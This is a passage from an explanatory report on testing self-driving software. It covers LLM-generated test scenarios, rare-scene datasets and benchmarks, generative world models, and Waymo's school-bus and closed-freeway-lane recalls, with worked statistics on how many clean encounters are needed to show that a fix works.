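Most of the methods above vary quantities that an engineer has already chosen, such as speeds and distances, so they cannot add a detail like Koopman's loose stop sign. Language models can help add such details because their training text describes many things that no driving engineer has listed.

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to write scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. The researchers ran selected scenarios with Autoware, including unsafe overtaking and a wrong-way driver in poor visibility. In most cases, the automatic count of rule violations matched the number human assessors expected, which supports both the scenarios and the counting method. The examples reproduce familiar dangers, so they don't show that the model can generate new ones.

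Hodge and colleagues used language models to run the whole search on a laptop. One model writes a scenario, and a second criticises it so that the first can revise it. A simulator runs the result and returns the measurements to the first model, which then either varies a successful scenario or tries something different. The team compared 512 scenarios from this process with 512 from each of two random generators, running every scenario 50 times.

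The system under test was a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a room without hitting obstacles. It completed about 80% of runs in the random scenarios, but it completed fewer and had more collisions in the agents' scenarios. The written descriptions helped explain the worse results by showing that two of the three worst scenarios had dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point, which gave the engineers a specific weakness to investigate.

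The agents produced less varied scenarios than the random generators. They usually chose the maximum number of tiles and obstacles and arranged them in circles, lines and diamonds. Some revised scenarios were unintentionally easy. The models also used more than ten obstacles, against their instructions, and when the researchers left out the description of the robot, the models put obstacles on its starting position. Hodge and colleagues recommend checking the scenarios with ordinary software and using random generation alongside the agents.

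Their experiment also shows why using language models does not automatically remove the limits engineers set. The agents could describe anything in words, but the file sent to the simulator contained only the positions, sizes and rotations of objects. If an agent had proposed a dog on an invisible leash, it could not have added one to the room. Someone has to add new objects and behaviours to the simulator, and recorded footage may be a quicker source of them.

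### When a car passes the hard test and fails the easy one

Searches that aim for difficult scenarios often assume that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier versions of it. For example, a car that avoids a van cutting in 15 metres ahead should also avoid one cutting in 25 metres ahead. Li and colleagues call this property rationality. A second property, determinacy, means that a car that completes a manoeuvre from the beginning can also complete it when the test starts partway through.

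They tested eight open-source driving systems and found that most lacked these properties, possibly because a system switches between strategies. With the van 15 metres away, it may brake hard, while at 25 metres it may try to change lanes and fail to do so safely. A developer who tested only at 15 metres would record a pass and miss any failure at 25 metres.

Commercial systems may be more consistent, but outsiders cannot run the same experiment on them. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot give strong guarantees and that developers should design for both properties. Until developers do, part of every test budget should go to easy and ordinary scenes.

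## Can recorded footage and generated worlds supply the missing cases?

Recorded video contains things that nobody would think of adding to a hand-built simulator, such as furniture on a freeway. Generative models can now also produce sensor data for scenes that no car has recorded. Researchers disagree about how well such material can prepare a car for unusual scenes it has not encountered.

### Finding rare clips

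Developers store far more footage than people can watch, so software has to search it. The simplest method is to write rules that search the labels other software has already given to the objects, lanes and movements in each recording. An engineer can then ask for every clip in which a road closure changed the car's route. But a rule can't find a person holding a loose stop sign if the only labels are "pedestrian" and "sign".

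Text search doesn't need those labels. A model trained on captioned pictures converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same to a written query. The search returns the images whose embeddings are closest to the query's. An engineer can find a sofa on the road by typing "sofa on the road", even if nobody has ever labelled a sofa, but has to think of that possibility first.

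Engineers can also run a driving model over the recordings and keep the clips where its output is uncertain or where several copies of it disagree. They don't have to describe the scenes in advance, but this method misses mistakes the model makes confidently, as do similar monitors in the car.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo (2025) combined rules with searches by Google's Gemini model to build a public set of difficult scenes. When they tried the method on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the software kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted roughly 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total. At that rate, a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week would still cover about 1,900 such miles in that time.

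### What the test sets contain

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) describes KITScenes LongTail, a German driving dataset recorded over two years. The team chose routes with many road works and junctions, then filtered the footage for accidents, closures and bad weather. They also included night driving, because about 88% of the scenes in the widely used nuScenes dataset take place in daylight.

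Ghosh and colleagues made ROADWork4D from dashcam videos of American road works. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) instead designed unfamiliar scenes for *Fail2Drive* in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

| Set | How the makers chose scenes | Size | Score | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | Rules, text search and human review | 4,021 clips of 20 seconds | Match with paths that people rated, from 4 to 10 | 8.135 |
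| KITScenes LongTail | Selected routes, events and manoeuvres | 1,000 clips of 9 seconds | Match with good and bad reference paths, from 0 to 10 | 5.06 |
| ROADWork4D | Dashcam videos of road works in 17 cities | 4,244 scenes, 2,201 of them in the driving test | Simulated driving, from 0 to 100 | 59.7 |
| Fail2Drive | New scenes paired with familiar ones | 100 pairs of simulated routes | Driving score combined with success rate, from 0 to 100 | 93.3, after tuning on the same test |

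The scores in different rows are not comparable. For WOD-E2E, people rated three possible paths through each scene from 0 to 10, and a model's planned path earns points by staying close to a highly rated one:

score = rating × 0.1^max(0, d − 1)

Here d is the path's distance from the rated path, divided by the permitted distance. At normal city speeds and above, a path may be up to 1 metre to the side after three seconds. A path 1.3 metres to the side of one rated 10 therefore scores 10 × 0.1^0.3, or about 5. The lowest possible score is 4, so even a car that turns right instead of left receives 4.

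Progress on this set has been slow. The planner Poutine scored 7.986 in 2025, *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May 2026, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reached 8.135 that October. Despite its apparently high score, Poutine added a threat in 65% of the difficult Waymo scenes that Sun and colleagues reviewed.

KITScenes gives 10 points for driving like the expert, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 for ignoring the instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for crashing. A path that matches none of the references gets 3.5, and jerky or winding paths lose up to two points. The best model, Nvidia's Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06, but its median was 3.5, the score for an unmatched path.

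For ROADWork4D, Ghosh and colleagues had to recover distances from a single camera, which can't distinguish a small, near scene from a large, distant one. They matched the videos with Google Street View images taken at known positions, then replayed and scored each human driver's path in a simulator with an independent map. The drivers had got through without incident, so a low score probably meant the reconstruction was wrong. The researchers kept only scenes scoring above 90, which may also have removed some of the hardest ones. Human paths in a set of difficult scenes from another dataset, recorded by specially equipped cars, scored only 85.

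The planners in this test received the exact positions of objects, so they did not have to detect them. The best, a version of Pluto that adds rule-based safety checks to a learned planner, scored 57.5 when other traffic replayed its recorded movements and 59.7 when the traffic could react. With replayed traffic, a purely rule-based planner scored 53.0 and three purely learned ones scored between 17.7 and 32.7. All the planners had trouble with the lane changes that temporary layouts required. Without the penalty for using lanes outside the human driver's route, Pluto's score with replayed traffic rose from 57.5 to 68.8.

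### One change to a familiar road

Fail2Drive pairs routes with the same location and traffic, but one route in each pair contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or hay bales blocking the road. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving models, and their success rates were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes.

The size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. For the four strongest models, the combined score fell by 53.6% when the car had to do something unfamiliar, such as wait at a completely blocked road. It fell by about 34% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 7.2% when it only had to slow down or stop.

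Small edits to a construction site in the CARLA simulator suggested that two driving models had learned to change lanes for a cone or a sign rather than for a blocked lane. PlanT 2.0, which receives exact object positions, went from a perfect score to zero when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when they removed the sign. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because cones often stand there in CARLA's road works.

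CARLA's driving score can hide such failures. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and other faults. If a collision multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that hits an obstacle and finishes the route gets 60, while one that correctly stops at a blocked road halfway along gets 50. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested models on gaps of different widths, including some too narrow to pass. In 12 runs at the impassable gaps, the model SimLingo hit the blockage every time and TransFuser++ stopped every time, but SimLingo averaged 52.2 and TransFuser++ averaged 40.6.

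### Scenes that no car has recorded

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, given what has happened so far and what the car does next. Engineers can run it repeatedly to generate a scene that responds to the car's driving.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Further training taught it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene in several ways:

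- They can change the car's driving, for example to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of giving way.
- They can edit the layout, including the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe the weather, the time of day or a whole new scene in words.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo would have recorded there. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Older methods reconstruct a recorded scene, and their images break down when the simulated car strays far from the original route, because no camera recorded those views. A generative model can create the missing views, though its quality is harder to keep stable in longer scenes.

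The British developer Wayve released a comparable model, GAIA-2, in 2025. Engineers specify the car's speed and steering, the positions of other road users, the weather, and road features such as lanes and crossings, and the model generates matching video for several cameras. Wayve can use it to vary a recorded scene or to stage a dangerous one, such as a sudden cut-in.

Waymo published sample videos but no measurements of fidelity. Researchers usually measure how closely generated images resemble real ones. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, improved reconstructed views by using depth they had recovered from dashcam videos. The views improved by up to 19% on measures of realism, but by only about 1% on measures that compare images more directly. Neither kind of measure shows whether driving software would respond to the generated scene as it would to the real one.

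A developer could test this by generating a copy of a recorded scene and comparing the paths that the software plans in each. But there may be no recording of a tornado to compare. Generated floods have another problem, because the surface can look convincing even if nobody has decided how deep the water is.

### How often would it happen?

Engineers can generate elephants as easily as floods, so the number of generated scenes doesn't show how often each occurs on real roads. Suppose a car mishandles 2% of generated floods and 20% of generated elephants. Floods would still cause more failures if the car met one every 100,000 miles and an elephant every 10 billion, because it would mishandle a flood every 5 million miles and an elephant every 50 billion.

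The 2% failure rate may also be wrong. If most generated floods are deep and most real ones are shallow, the rate on the road will differ even if every image is perfectly realistic.

Those frequencies have to come from records of ordinary driving. Xu and colleagues' 0.03% is a rough estimate for all their categories combined. It applies to the roads where Waymo collected the data and leaves out anything their search missed. ROADWork4D can't provide even a rough frequency for road works, because all its source videos show them.

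### More data or better reasoning?

Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* that researchers rely on too few datasets. They found 647 papers that introduced real-world driving datasets, covering nearly 50 countries, but most researchers use only a handful of these datasets. When they ran the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 on little-used footage from India and from Northern Europe in bad weather, it misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users had priority. They show selected examples without error rates, so the paper doesn't establish how common these failures are.

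Yu and colleagues argue in their survey that the main bottleneck is reasoning instead, although they accept that perception is not solved. PlanT 2.0's results support part of this argument, because its combined score fell by 25% on Fail2Drive's changed routes even though it was given the exact position of every object.

Extra training can close much of that gap. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) gave SimLingo further training based on simulated drives, which raised its average score across the four kinds of changed route from 58.8 to 68.8. On routes that called for unfamiliar behaviour, the score rose from 31.2 to 62.0. But on routes with harmless distractions, where the car should keep driving, it fell from 86.8 to 80.7. The extra training may have made the model react too readily, replacing some dangerous failures with needless manoeuvres.

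The evidence that reasoning helps is also mixed. On KITScenes, four driving models that reason before planning scored between 3.13 and 5.06, while three models without this step scored between 2.74 and 3.52. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general-purpose model not specially trained for driving, scored 4.18 using only the current front-camera image, the car's past path and a driving instruction. Broad knowledge therefore seems to help in unusual scenes.

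However, the models' planned paths often do not match their written reasoning. Wagner and colleagues compared each planned path with four stated actions, covering steering and acceleration in two parts of the next five seconds. All four matched in only 14% of scenes for Alpamayo 2 and 50% for the most consistent model. Requiring all four to match is a strict test. Alpamayo 2's individual actions matched 56% of the time, and if those matches were independent, all four would match in only about 10% of scenes.

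For most models, the written plan was better than the path the model produced. Converting the stated actions directly into a path improved the results of eight of the ten models. The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, which were also the best planners. Hiding Alpamayo 2's written reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path left its score almost unchanged, at 5.10 instead of 5.06. Learning to reason may have helped the model during training, but the text it writes while driving has little effect on its path.

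Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BLUE* that written reasoning can even make driving worse. It improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5% of simulated routes but worsened it on 23.6%. They added a small network that decides when SimLingo should write out its reasoning, which raised the success rate from 67% to 76% and cut the average processing time from 1.4 seconds to 0.55. At 30 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in 1.4 seconds.

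Other researchers leave the driving model unchanged and add explicit checks around it. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a rule-based checker rejects unsafe paths, and a language model then chooses an alternative, such as creeping forward or reversing. This improved three driving models on Fail2Drive, mainly by preventing collisions. Sometimes the car stopped and stayed stopped because the system had no acceptable manoeuvre available.

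In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined existing driving models with programmed skills, such as passing an obstacle, and a small vision-language model that suggests which skill is needed. They measured the system's success rates on Fail2Drive before and after using Fail2Drive's routes to revise it.

| Driving model | Alone | With ROSE-Drive, before revision on Fail2Drive | After revision |
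|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 64% | 82% | 89% |
| SimLingo | 67% | 80% | 92% |

The middle column is a better guide to how the system handles scenes it has never encountered. It shows 18 of AutoMoT's 25 points of improvement and about half of SimLingo's. The remaining gains came after the developers had seen the test, as did the benchmark's leading score of 93.3. Even the middle column doesn't test the system in a wholly new world, because Huang and colleagues had developed the skills on other routes in the same simulator.

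The final system successfully completed 60 of 62 routes from another benchmark. It completed 50 when simple decision trees replaced the vision-language model, and 27 when a rule-based path search replaced the learned driving model. Neither more driving data nor written reasoning seems sufficient alone. The largest gains on unfamiliar scenes came from systems in which general knowledge and explicit checks could change the car's path.

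### Strange scenes and ordinary ones

Test sets chosen for their unusual scenes provide little information about odd behaviour in ordinary scenes, such as stopping for no reason at an empty junction. Scoring can also penalise such behaviour only lightly. WOD-E2E's raters deduct two points for a safety fault but only one for needless braking, so a path with a pointless hard stop can still score 9 out of 10.

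Fail2Drive's unchanged routes are more informative about everyday mistakes, since SimLingo failed about one in five of them. But even these encounters are staged, so a developer looking for odd responses also needs a random sample of ordinary driving.

The sample has to be large. If a new software version drives through 10,000 ordinary ten-second clips without a needless stop, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 clips. At a rate just under that limit, a fleet that drives 144 million ten-second stretches a week could still make about 43,000 needless stops a week.

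## Do software fixes remove the behaviour?

A robotaxi company can update its whole fleet within days, often before it files the recall, but a completed update does not prove that the behaviour has stopped. After Waymo released software to stop its cars passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes, both manoeuvres happened again.

### School buses: a change in prediction

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. Other drivers must generally stop and wait until these signals end. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes stopped and then moved off too early.

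The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way while the stop arm was still out.

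Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before that release. Waymo could not have found the fault during those miles, because it did not exist yet.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first event it knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo found the event through its own field monitoring. The same day, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, steered around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. Wessling's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (2025) reports that a local television station, WXIA-TV, aired a video of the manoeuvre. Waymo gives no location for its first known event, so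 it is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same one.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of that single media report. The agency judged that earlier incidents were very likely, since the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while examining an increase in how often the cars passed school buses. On 30 October the company decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. It deployed the hotfix in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls "successful validation", which it does not describe further. The new software no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. It knew of no collisions but linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour. The last was on 14 November, and that car may not yet have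 received the update.

### What Austin's buses recorded

Most of the known violations come from Austin, where school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. By 24 November the school district had documented 19. In one, a Waymo stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's schools recorded six more.

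The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it had a fix. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo kept its cars running because it believed the recent updates were sufficient.

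At least five of the 19 violations came after Waymo said it had issued an update, according to a news report reposted as techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Some of those cars may not have received it yet. But the district reported another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the last car was due to get the new software. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) puts the district's total at 20 in early January.

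The best-documented violation happened on 12 January 2026 and is described in a preliminary NTSB account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children on East Oltorf Street. Four passenger vehicles drove past the bus while the Waymo waited. Its software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. The NTSB is also examining an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

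On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether "most" means six out of ten or 60 out of 100. Opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found the fix inadequate, but the agency could later demand a new or wider recall. Waymo responded that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

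### Closed freeway lanes: two recalls in six months

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times. Six of these incidents were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

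Waymo started installing a fix on 16 June, began resuming freeway trips on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

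Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November because of two incidents, which Paoletto (2026) describes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The car on Highway 280 briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its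 other markets too. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, dates that decision to 18 November, but Waymo announced it on 17 November.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One covers closed lanes, and the company was still developing the remedy at the end of the month. The other covers junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. This second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally remember that the officer was there and wait. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

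| Recall | Cars | Report to NHTSA | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses (25E084) | 3,067 | 10 December 2025 | Complete on 17 November 2025 |
| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | 3,871 | 12 June 2026 | Complete on 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | 19 November 2026 | In development |
| Manual traffic control | 4,488 | 19 November 2026 | Complete on 6 November 2026 |

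Press accounts disagree on some of these figures. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that the November recalls covered 3,871 cars, but that is the figure for the June recall, which included only Waymo's fifth-generation system. The November figure is 4,488 because it also includes the sixth generation. The June recall has several dates because Waymo decided on it on 8 June, NHTSA dates the company's report to 12 June, and Waymo submitted further versions on 17 June and 2 July.

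### Why did the behaviour return?

A recall describes a behaviour, such as passing a stopped school bus, but an update usually corrects one cause of it. If the behaviour is reported again after the update, the original cause may remain, a different cause may have produced the same result, or people may have recorded more of the events.

The violation on 12 January had a different cause, at least in part. The car stopped correctly and moved only after a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. The hotfix could have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented this. Prevention would have required a different safeguard, such as a rule that a car must not move while its sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the remote agent answers. It is also unclear why the software needed a remote agent's answer, since the bus had flashing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight.

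One case can't account for most of the incidents in NHTSA's count, and the public evidence doesn't show what caused the others. Cars with the new software may still have moved off to clear the way for a bus, which would mean the hotfix failed at its main task. Or the cars may have failed to recognise the signals, which would be a separate fault that Waymo had not fixed.

Better recording probably explains part of the total. In December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) as part of its search for similar incidents. Requests like this can uncover events not previously reported by witnesses or from camera footage. But Austin's cameras were filming before and after the update, so better recording is a weaker explanation there, unless staff began checking the footage more carefully.

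The fleet also drove much more after the update than before it, which makes "most" a poor measure of whether the fix helped. Imagine 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix, at 2 million miles a week, and 30 in 35 school weeks afterwards, at an average of 4 million:

Before: 20 / 18 million miles = 1.11 per million miles

After: 30 / 140 million miles = 0.21 per million miles

In this example, 60% of the violations happened after the fix, even though the fix cut the violation rate by about 80%. The real improvement could be much smaller, or there could be none. To find out, NHTSA would need the mileage and preferably the number of buses the cars met.

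Better recording is less likely to explain the entries into closed lanes. Waymo had been restricting freeway trips because of these events since April, so it already had good reason to count them carefully. The original cause could have remained, since the June remedy only had to make the mistake less likely. But Waymo's only explanation for the autumn entries is "unusual circumstances". Some may have involved sixth-generation cars, which the June recall did not cover. The published accounts of the November recall also do not show whether any cars entered closed lanes between the return to freeways in late June and 1 October. If none did, a later software release may have weakened the fix, as the August 2025 release disrupted a feature that had worked before.

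### The comparison with human drivers

Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass buses. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the company has maintained its cars were better than human drivers even before the fix. He disagrees, and his rough calculation suggests they were perhaps ten times worse.

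Either result is possible, depending on the mileage used. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes works out at one per 84,000 miles. Austin's 19 violations occurred over about 14 weeks of the school year, when the national fleet drove roughly 28 million miles. The table shows how the comparison changes with the share of those miles driven in Austin.

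| Austin's share of the miles | Miles per violation | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | Nearly six times as often |
| 5% | 74,000 | Slightly more often |
| 10% | 147,000 | A little over half as often |

Even with the right share, dividing by the number of stopped school buses each group met would be fairer than dividing by miles, because miles include freeway driving, where school buses don't stop for children.

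Waymo also points out that no collision occurred and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a child may step out from behind the bus, where the car's sensors can't detect her until she is close. The law requires drivers to stop partly for that reason.

Human drivers seem to learn from being caught. Koopman cites a reoffending rate of only 2% among drivers in Austin, and argues that a person with dozens of violations would probably have lost their licence. Counting violations per "driver" is unfair to Waymo, because one piece of software drives as much as thousands of people. But his comparison is fair in one respect, because a person normally stops committing a violation after getting a ticket, while Waymo's cars continued after the company had identified the fault and changed the software.

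### Replaying the events that went wrong

The natural first check on a fix is to replay each illegal pass with the new software and confirm that the car stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm.

Replay suits this fault unusually well because the correct response is to stay still. The simulated car's viewpoint therefore matches the recording for as long as the real car waited. Closed lanes are harder to replay because a car that behaves correctly will leave the recorded route.

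Engineers should also alter the recordings to check that the fix isn't too narrow. For example, they could change how long the bus waits, have the car approach from a side street, or add impatient drivers who overtake. Other tests should check that the car still makes way for a city bus pulling out or an ambulance behind it, as Waymo intended when it added the feature.

### Keeping the fault from coming back

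Software companies keep the tests from earlier faults in a regression suite, which every new version must pass. A good suite should therefore include tests with stopped school buses, even when the engineers have changed nothing that seems related to them.

The August 2025 release is an example of why. The engineers had changed a prediction method, and the new forecasts may well have been more accurate on average, so a test of the prediction module alone could have shown an improvement. A test of the whole car might have shown it moving off past a stop arm, but only if the simulated bus had waited long enough, and in the right position, for the software to treat the car as an obstruction. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had such a test at the time.

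Engineers can also add a trigger that saves a recording whenever the car moves near a bus with its stop arm extended. The trigger won't fire if the software fails to recognise the stop arm, but footage from the buses' own cameras would provide an independent check.

### Releasing an update in stages

A company can install an update on a few cars first, look for problems and then install it on the rest. This limits the harm from a bad update, but a small group of cars may not meet enough school buses to reveal a rare fault.

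Assume, for illustration, that a fault makes a car pass illegally once in 200 encounters with stopped school buses. If the first group of cars meets 100 such buses, the chance that at least one car makes the mistake is:

1 − (1 − 1/200)^100 = about 39%

The company would therefore probably miss the fault, and would need about 600 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it. Waymo's August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation under it came on 22 September, so the earlier, smaller deployment apparently did not expose the problem.

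### How many clean encounters are enough?

The rule of three, explained earlier for miles, also works for encounters. If cars with the new software meet n stopped school buses and pass none illegally, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 3/n per encounter. The table converts this into time on the road, assuming one encounter per 5,000 miles during term. That figure is invented because Waymo doesn't publish the actual rate.

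| Clean encounters | Highest rate still plausible | School weeks at 2 million miles a week | School weeks at 6 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 75 | 25 |

On the same assumption, the cars would have met nearly 700 stopped buses during the 12 days of the November 2025 rollout. If the update spread evenly through the fleet, cars with the new software would have had about half of those encounters. Even if they had handled every one correctly, that would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 115 encounters. Waymo could have had good reasons to deploy the hotfix quickly, since the old software was known to be worse, but the rollout alone could not have shown that the problem was solved.

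The company must also decide what rate of illegal passes is acceptable. At 6 million miles a week, the fleet would meet 1,200 stopped buses, so a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean more than one illegal pass a week.

Counting encounters also prevents summer driving from making a fix look better than it is. A fleet could drive tens of millions of miles in July and meet hardly any school buses. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays. A violation also leads to a citation only if someone notices it. If cameras and witnesses catch half of all violations, a company needs twice as many encounters without a known violation to reach the same bound.

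Some encounters are also more informative than others. If 2% of them involve a car coming out of a side street, as happened in Atlanta, 3,000 clean encounters include only 60 from side streets. The upper bound on the failure rate for side streets is then one in 20, not one in 1,000. Engineers should therefore set a separate target for each important type of encounter, and use simulation and track tests for types that are too rare on the road.

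For closed lanes, the number of different closures is a safer basis for judging the whole fleet than the number of times cars pass them, because many cars may meet the same closure. If 100 cars pass one well-marked closure correctly, this shows that the software can handle that layout, which is much less informative than 100 successes at 100 different sites. Failures also cluster, with seven cars entering closed lanes on 18 May alone. If the fleet passed 300 different closures without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about one closure in 100.

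When incidents cluster, a company can also limit how many more occur. After one car enters a closed lane, the operator can immediately keep the others off that stretch of road while engineers look for the cause. Removing the cars from freeways is more reliable, but it doesn't correct the software. Koopman lists similar temporary measures for school buses, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

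Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must show the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely. It plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. The specialist protects road workers, but Waymo will have to decide whether it counts as a failure when the specialist takes over just before the car reaches the cones.
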